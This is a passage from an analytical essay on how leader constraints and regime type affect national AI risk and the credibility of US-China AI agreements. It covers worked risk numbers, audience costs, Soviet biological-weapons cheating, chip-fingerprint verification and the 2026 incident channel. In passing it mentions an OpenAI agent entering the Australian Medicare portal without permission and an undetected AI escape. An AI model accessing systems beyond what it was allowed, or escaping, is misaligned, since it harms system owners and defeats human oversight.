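Few rulers can be sure of 20 years anyway. Those who have ruled longest are often old, and many don't name a successor because doing so creates a rival. The evidence for Olson's argument is also mixed. Jones and Olken cite research showing that property rights improve the longer an autocrat stays in power, but in their own data neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted how growth changed after the leader's death. That finding does not refute Olson, because time already served is an imperfect guide to how long a ruler expects to remain. An institutionalized party might meet his condition better than any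 individual, because it can expect to outlive its current leader.

### A worked example

Even if unconstrained leaders are as likely to be cautious as reckless, they can be much more dangerous on average. To use invented numbers, suppose a country with a constrained leader runs a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe each year, because courts, colleagues or voters block the leader's worst ideas and some of the best ones. Suppose also that half of all unconstrained leaders are ten times safer, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, and the other half are ten times more reckless, with a yearly risk of 10%. The average yearly risk under an unconstrained leader is then about 5%, five times the risk under a constrained one.

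If the yearly risk is r and one leader rules for 30 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is (1 − r)³⁰.

| Leader | Yearly risk | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1% | 74% |
| Unconstrained and safe | 0.1% | 97% |
| Unconstrained and reckless | 10% | 4% |
| Unconstrained, on average | 5.05% | 51% |

A safe unconstrained leader does 23 percentage points better than a constrained leader, but a reckless unconstrained leader does 70 points worse. Overall, the constrained system is safer, at 74% compared with 51% for the unconstrained system. The two systems would be equally safe if about three in four unconstrained leaders were the safe kind.

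If a leader's errors add to the risk instead of multiplying it, the safe leader still runs a risk of 0.1%, which is 0.9 percentage points below the constrained leader's, but the reckless one runs a risk of 1.9%, which is 0.9 points above. The reckless leader's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 56%, and the average for unconstrained leaders is 77%, slightly better than the constrained leader's 74%. Whether variable leadership is worse therefore depends on how much damage a reckless leader can do compared with how much good a safe one can do.

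Multiplication seems more realistic than addition when safeguards work in layers. If a safety test catches nine out of ten dangerous models, a leader who abolishes it lets ten times as many through. Also abolishing a second test that independently catches nine out of ten of the rest lets through a hundred times as many. A cautious leader can't have an equally large effect, because a 1% risk can fall by at most one percentage point. But if most of the danger comes from companies abroad, one leader can change the total risk only a little either way, and addition may be more accurate.

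Changing leaders could also make things worse. If a new unconstrained leader came to power every ten years, again with even odds of being safe or reckless, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 30 years would fall from 51% to 30%. One reckless decade is usually enough to cause a catastrophe, and a country is more likely to get a reckless leader if it has three leaders instead of one. Economic growth can recover under a better leader, as China's did under Deng Xiaoping after Mao's economic policies, but a good successor would not help after an irreversible catastrophe.

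### Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping has moved China a long way from the collective leadership that followed Mao. In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. In October 2022 Xi began a third term as the party's general secretary. His allies filled the party's top committee, and he had no obvious successor. He has also acted against the top military commanders. In October 2025 the authorities announced that the party had expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, and in January 2026 they announced that another vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, was under investigation.

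Xi would probably count as personalist on most of Way and Weeks's questions. High office depends heavily on his favor and he controls the security forces, but his relatives are not in line to succeed him. Their index classifies Mao as personalist but not Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s, and Xi now seems closer to Mao on this measure. The nuclear evidence is a limited guide to China, because much of it comes from countries such as Libya and Iraq, whose officials were far less capable than China's.

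Xi's statements on AI include both enthusiasm and caution. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. That July he asked whether every province needed to build up AI, computing power and electric cars. His question was about waste, but it shows he is willing to criticize a fashionable industry, something his subordinates could not safely do until he had.

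Ministries still work out most Chinese AI policy among themselves. Xi matters most when they cannot settle a question, or when someone has to halt a project the leadership has praised. If he became convinced that a model was too dangerous, he could probably stop its training faster than any democratic leader could, but probably no one would overrule him if he dismissed the warning.

Nobody outside a small circle knows which Xi would do. He is 73, so China's response to AI over the next 30 years will also depend on at least one successor. If the party recovered some control when Xi left, it could restrain his successor. Otherwise, the successor would inherit Xi's powers but might not share his views.

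### Donald Trump

Trump's statements on AI guardrails changed within about ten weeks. In September 2026, he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" in a phone call that a Los Angeles audience could hear, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that he also credited his administration with stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House Accord.

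After his party lost both chambers of Congress, Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails." He was open to working with Democrats on them but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he again opposed "globalist regulation" but also told the other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports.

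Trump insisted throughout that the United States must stay ahead of China and that nobody should stifle AI. His willingness in November to discuss domestic rules with Democrats was new, though he did not make clear how far he would go. The timing suggests that losing the midterms influenced him, since he would soon need Democratic votes to pass any legislation. If so, the election constrained him, as elections are supposed to do. But so far he has changed only what he says, and he could change it back just as easily.

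His September post clearly states the personalist view that a good leader makes rules unnecessary. As the worked example shows, a strong and smart president might be safer than any set of rules, but the same powers would pass to the next president, who might be neither strong nor smart.

### How far does presidential control weaken the democratic advantage?

An American president can do a great deal about AI without Congress, as the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. A president also appoints the heads of the agencies that deal with AI companies and can choose to enforce a rule weakly. On these matters, American policy depends more on one person's judgment than people might expect in a democracy.

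Veto players who prevent Congress from regulating AI companies can also prevent it from limiting how the president uses powers he already has. Congress wrote the export-control law behind the Anthropic order and could vote to narrow it, but the president could veto the change, and the new majority is too small to override a veto on its own.

Presidential control has weakened democracy's ability to stop a bad decision quickly more than it has weakened democracy's other advantages. Scientists and reporters can still publicize dangers without the president's permission, as they did throughout the summer of 2026. Trump could not repeal California's AI law by executive order, and he could not keep his party in control of Congress. Xi faces no comparable opponents. But Congress restrains the president less than it used to, and its investigations, like lawsuits, can take longer than an AI company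 needs to train and release a model.

A president's limited time in office also protects the country less from AI than from most other dangers, because replacing a reckless president at the next election could be too late. With the example's invented numbers, four years under a reckless and unconstrained president would carry a 34% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 4% under a constrained one.

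## Whose promises on AI safety can other states believe?

The limits on leaders' power also affect whether foreigners believe their promises. This matters for AI because a government that slows its own companies will want to know that its rivals are slowing theirs. Political scientists have some evidence that democracies keep their word more often than autocracies, but the history of arms control suggests that inspection matters more than regime type. The United States and China announced several understandings on AI in late 2026, but neither government has explained how anyone would check them.

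### Why democracies might be easier to believe

Governments can learn little from each other's promises unless breaking them would hurt whoever made them. James Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that some of this harm can come from the leader's own public. If voters would punish a president for backing down after he publicly threatened to defend an ally, he would hesitate to make the threat as a bluff, so an opponent should take it more seriously. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. Fearon suggested that democracies can usually create larger audience costs, because voters can remove a leader who embarrasses them.

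He was writing about military threats, but the idea also applies to treaties. For example, a president who told voters that American companies had stopped training dangerous models would look foolish if a newspaper found one still in training.

Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff (2002) offer a different reason in their study of trade agreements, *Why Democracies Cooperate More*. When prices rise, voters can't easily tell whether their leader gave in to an industry that wanted protection from imports or was just unlucky. If the leader has signed a trade agreement, foreign partners will complain publicly about any violation, so when they don't complain, voters can infer that the leader probably kept to it. A leader who keeps to the agreement is then less likely to lose office in a recession. This matters more to leaders who face elections, so democracies should be more likely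 to sign agreements. In data from 1951 to 1992, two democracies were roughly twice as likely to form a trade agreement as a democracy and an autocracy, and about four times as likely as two autocracies.

The argument depends on the foreign partner noticing the violation. Exporters notice a new tariff the day they have to pay it, but nobody abroad would automatically notice a secret training run.

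The evidence on which regimes keep the agreements they sign is mixed. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) found that autocracies were more likely to break a military alliance after a new leader came to power with different supporters, while such changes mattered much less in democracies. But Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found that democracies were less likely than autocracies to come to an ally's aid in war. Beth Simmons (2000) found that countries with a strong rule of law complied more with their promises to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict currency payments, but that democracy itself did not help once she accounted for the rule of law.

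### Why the advantage is smaller than it looks

People inside an autocratic regime can sometimes punish its leader, as voters can in a democracy. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that a dictator's threats are credible if these insiders can remove him, have reason to do so when he backs down, and are visible enough for foreigners to know this. She found that countries resisted military threats from party-led autocracies about as often as those from democracies, but resisted threats from personalist rulers more often.

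On this account, China's promises were more believable when the Politburo could punish a leader who broke them. Xi Jinping's colleagues probably can't punish him now, and even if they could, foreigners might not be reassured, because they know so little about Politburo meetings.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) doubt that audience costs matter much even in democracies. They examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any leaders who had felt bound by their own public threats. Leaders usually kept their threats vague so that they could back down, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier statements. Similarly, in Stephen Chaudoin's (2014) survey experiment on trade agreements, people who already had strong views about trade hardly cared whether a policy broke an agreement.

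American withdrawals from agreements fit this criticism well. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. In 2018 Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. He had campaigned against both agreements, so leaving them pleased many of his voters. A new president loses little by breaking a predecessor's promise and may even gain from it.

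A formal treaty is only somewhat safer. Approving one takes 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, but in practice a president can withdraw without the Senate's consent. In 1972 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve a treaty limiting missile defenses. George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the following June.

However, the United States left all these agreements openly. If it openly abandoned a joint pause on AI training, China could restart its own training the same day. If China resumed in secret, American companies might keep their training paused for months while Chinese ones caught up. A partner that leaves openly is therefore less dangerous than one that pretends to comply, but few governments would give up anything permanent in return for a promise that may last only until the next election.

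### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for almost 20 years. It had signed the treaty in April 1972, together with the United States and Britain. The treaty, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation.

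Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. Together with the military's laboratories, the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

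On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city in the Urals. At least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. He heard this secondhand from colleagues.

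The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The lie was plausible because people can catch anthrax from meat, and livestock near the city were dying of it. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from their autopsies.

A Russian émigré magazine in West Germany reported the outbreak within months, and the American government publicly asked about it in March 1980. Western experts disagreed about what had happened. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Richard Nixon to end the American biological weapons program in 1969, thought the meat story was plausible. Soviet doctors repeated it to American audiences as late as 1988.

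Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the program was. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the city's party chief. Meselson then took a team to Sverdlovsk, where the hidden samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team also found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip on April 2, running about four kilometers south from the laboratory in line with that day's wind. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line. The team published its results in 1994, 15 years after the leak.

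The American government also committed a violation, though a far smaller one. After Nixon ordered the destruction of toxin weapons in 1970, CIA officers secretly kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. The comparison only partly favors democracy. A program employing tens of thousands of people is much easier to hide in a closed country than in an open one, but a few grams of poison could have stayed hidden in either.

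### When does a government keep its word?

A simple condition combines the costs at home and abroad. A government that thinks only of its own interests will keep a promise if

G < pS + A

where G is what it would gain by cheating, p is the probability that other countries detect the cheating, S is the penalty they would then impose, and A is the cost at home. Suppose that G is 10, S is 20 and A is 3.

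| | Chance of detection (p) | Expected cost of cheating (pS + A) | Gain from cheating (G) | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 0.6 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| Closed country | 0.2 | 7 | 10 | No |
| Closed country with inspections | 0.5 | 13 | 10 | Yes |

With these numbers, the promise holds whenever the chance of detection is above 35%. In an open country, reporters and whistleblowers might make detection that likely, but a closed country would need inspectors. A closed country's leaders may also face no penalty at home for cheating, which would make A zero. The chance of detection would then have to be above 50%, so inspections would have to be slightly better than those in the table.

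The Soviet Union behaved differently when inspectors were present. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, it destroyed 1,846 of them and let American inspectors verify this. In the same years, also under Mikhail Gorbachev, it continued to develop biological weapons that nobody inspected. Regime type cannot explain the contrast, because the same regime did both. But inspection was not the only difference, since missiles are easier to count than microbes and Gorbachev wanted to get rid of many of the missiles anyway.

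The condition fails if the gain from cheating is too large. If G is 30 instead of 10, a government comes out ahead by cheating even when detection is certain, because it loses only 23 in total. Advanced AI could offer a gain that large. A government that expected the first superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might not fear sanctions, especially if it thought nobody could impose them afterward.

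Inspection also does nothing to stop a state from openly withdrawing from an agreement, since everyone already knows it has left. Trump probably expected both S and A to be small when he left the Paris and Iran agreements.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments rarely use inspection to make up for a lack of trust, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is complying, but what they see may also help its enemies attack it. Sometimes any access that would be enough to verify compliance would also leave the country too exposed, and then there is no deal even if both sides would rather not pay for an arms race.

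Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. Saddam Hussein worried that weapons inspectors would also learn how his bodyguards and security services worked. He had good reason, because American intelligence used the inspections to spy on his regime, and American and British aircraft bombed some of its security offices in 1998.

Democracies object to intrusive inspection too. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after more than six years of negotiations. It argued that the system would not catch cheaters but could expose American biodefense work and drug companies' trade secrets.

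AI makes the problem worse in some ways, because an inspector with full access to a data center could steal a model's weights, learn how the military uses the model, or find a way to sabotage the chips. So recent proposals are meant to answer a narrow question, such as whether a large training run took place, without revealing anything else.

Yonadav Shavit (2023) described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model. It works in roughly four steps:

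1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that identifies the model's weights at that moment but does not reveal them.
2. The developer declares its large training runs and keeps records of them.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that their fingerprints match the declared runs.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats small parts of the training to make sure that the records are genuine.

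Random checks can detect a large violation with a small sample. If a country secretly uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of the chips used is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. They need to examine 69 chips for a 50% chance and about 300 for a 95% chance, even if the country has a million chips.

But inspectors can only sample the chips they know about. A government could build a hidden data center with smuggled or domestically made chips, and as training becomes more efficient, it could be smaller. Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales might reveal it. An employee might too, but an engineer in Shanghai who reported a secret government site to foreign inspectors would be taking an enormous risk. So verification can't entirely replace openness.

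*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identified six largely independent ways to check whether countries are following rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. It concluded that countries could eventually use these approaches, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the tools. A treaty signed now would have to rely on cruder methods, such as sending people to inspect data centers and read their records.

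### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

The United States and China made an earlier promise about computers in September 2015, when Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Neither side had inspection rights, so the United States had to rely on its own spies and security companies to judge whether China was complying. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

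At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

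The US and Chinese accounts of the September agreement mostly match. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another meeting by the end of November, but they differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence," but Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording."

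The larger disagreement is about where the talks should lead. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance," according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Three days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

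In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television had suggested two conditions before the talks: that the United States separate real security threats from ordinary competition, and that it prove any rules also bind American companies, with third-party audits of companies such as Anthropic given as an example. The request for proof is partly a debating point, since China doesn't require such audits either, but it also raises a reasonable question about credibility. A White House that relies on voluntary commitments at home can't guarantee that American companies will keep a promise it makes abroad.

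### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement, but as Stan points out, the White House did not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the channel to cover an AI agent that gets into websites or other systems without permission. Kyle Chan expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal would count as an incident under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's.

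Triolo also said that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Neither has a complete set of such rules: the United States has no federal requirement for frontier AI companies, and China's four-hour rule for cybersecurity incidents may not cover an agent that attacks someone else's network. Even with reporting rules, American officials couldn't warn Beijing about an escape that a company such as OpenAI had not yet noticed.

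A working channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent inside its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A quick call might help, but a government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to claim it was an accident. To be believed, the caller might have to hand over the agent's records, which raises the same problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because the records could reveal how the model works and which weaknesses the agent exploited.

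Past hotlines between the United States and China have also gone unused when they were needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

The channel might be more useful to Washington than to Beijing. Chinese officials can already read about many American incidents in the press, while American officials learn little about accidents in Chinese laboratories. For the same reason, Washington would have more trouble knowing whether China was reporting everything.

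### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had reached an agreement on military AI. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

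China's public account is much vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no limits on military systems. The leaders may have said more in private, but China has not publicly promised what Bessent described.

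Trump said on November 20 that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details about what they would cover or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Exchange views on risks and benefits, next meeting by November | The same | What the talks should produce |
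| Incident channel (September) | A channel for "super intelligence" incidents | A channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers and how quickly |
| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in military decisions, no autonomy in major actions | AI should remain under human control | What counts as "major," what a human must approve, how to check |
| Guardrails (November) | "Joint guardrails" | No matching announcement known | Everything |

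The promise on military AI would be extremely hard to verify. A drone looks the same whether a person approves each strike or only switches the system on, and a software update can change it from one mode to the other. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither side had explained how it would monitor the agreement.

Here p is close to zero, so the promise will hold only where the gain from breaking it is small. The gain is plausibly small for nuclear weapons, since no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A small gain is less plausible for drones or cyberattacks, where a system that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't.

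These understandings also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Trump telling Xi that they will never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." That is a weak assurance for AI, which will remain a danger long after Trump leaves office. None of the understandings is a treaty, so the next president could ignore them without giving notice. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after losing the midterms, and that Chinese officials were unsure whom to talk to in a divided administration.

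### The missing November meeting and the G20

The follow-up dialogue was a small test of whether the two governments would keep a promise. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese news outlet, reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27, but no other outlet is known to have reported that date. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. By the beginning of December, neither government was known to have announced that it had taken place. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting by a few days, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence that either side broke its word. It was also unclear whether the incident channel was working. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent said only that the two countries "are establishing" it, in a speech reported on November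 11.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up much of their time, because the tariff truce expires on January 10 and they have not finished a deal to reduce some tariffs. In late November, Beijing was also responding to reports that Washington planned new tariffs (Africanews, *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs*, 2026). Neither government is known to have said what it wants to achieve on AI in Miami.

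American chip restrictions could make an AI agreement harder to reach. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centers. China's commerce ministry complained on December 1 that such measures departed from what the two leaders had agreed, according to World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. Washington never publicly promised to stop restricting chips, and Bessent treats the restrictions as separate from AI safety. But if Beijing sees them as a broken promise, it may be less willing to let American inspectors into its data centers or to believe an American warning about an escaped AI agent.
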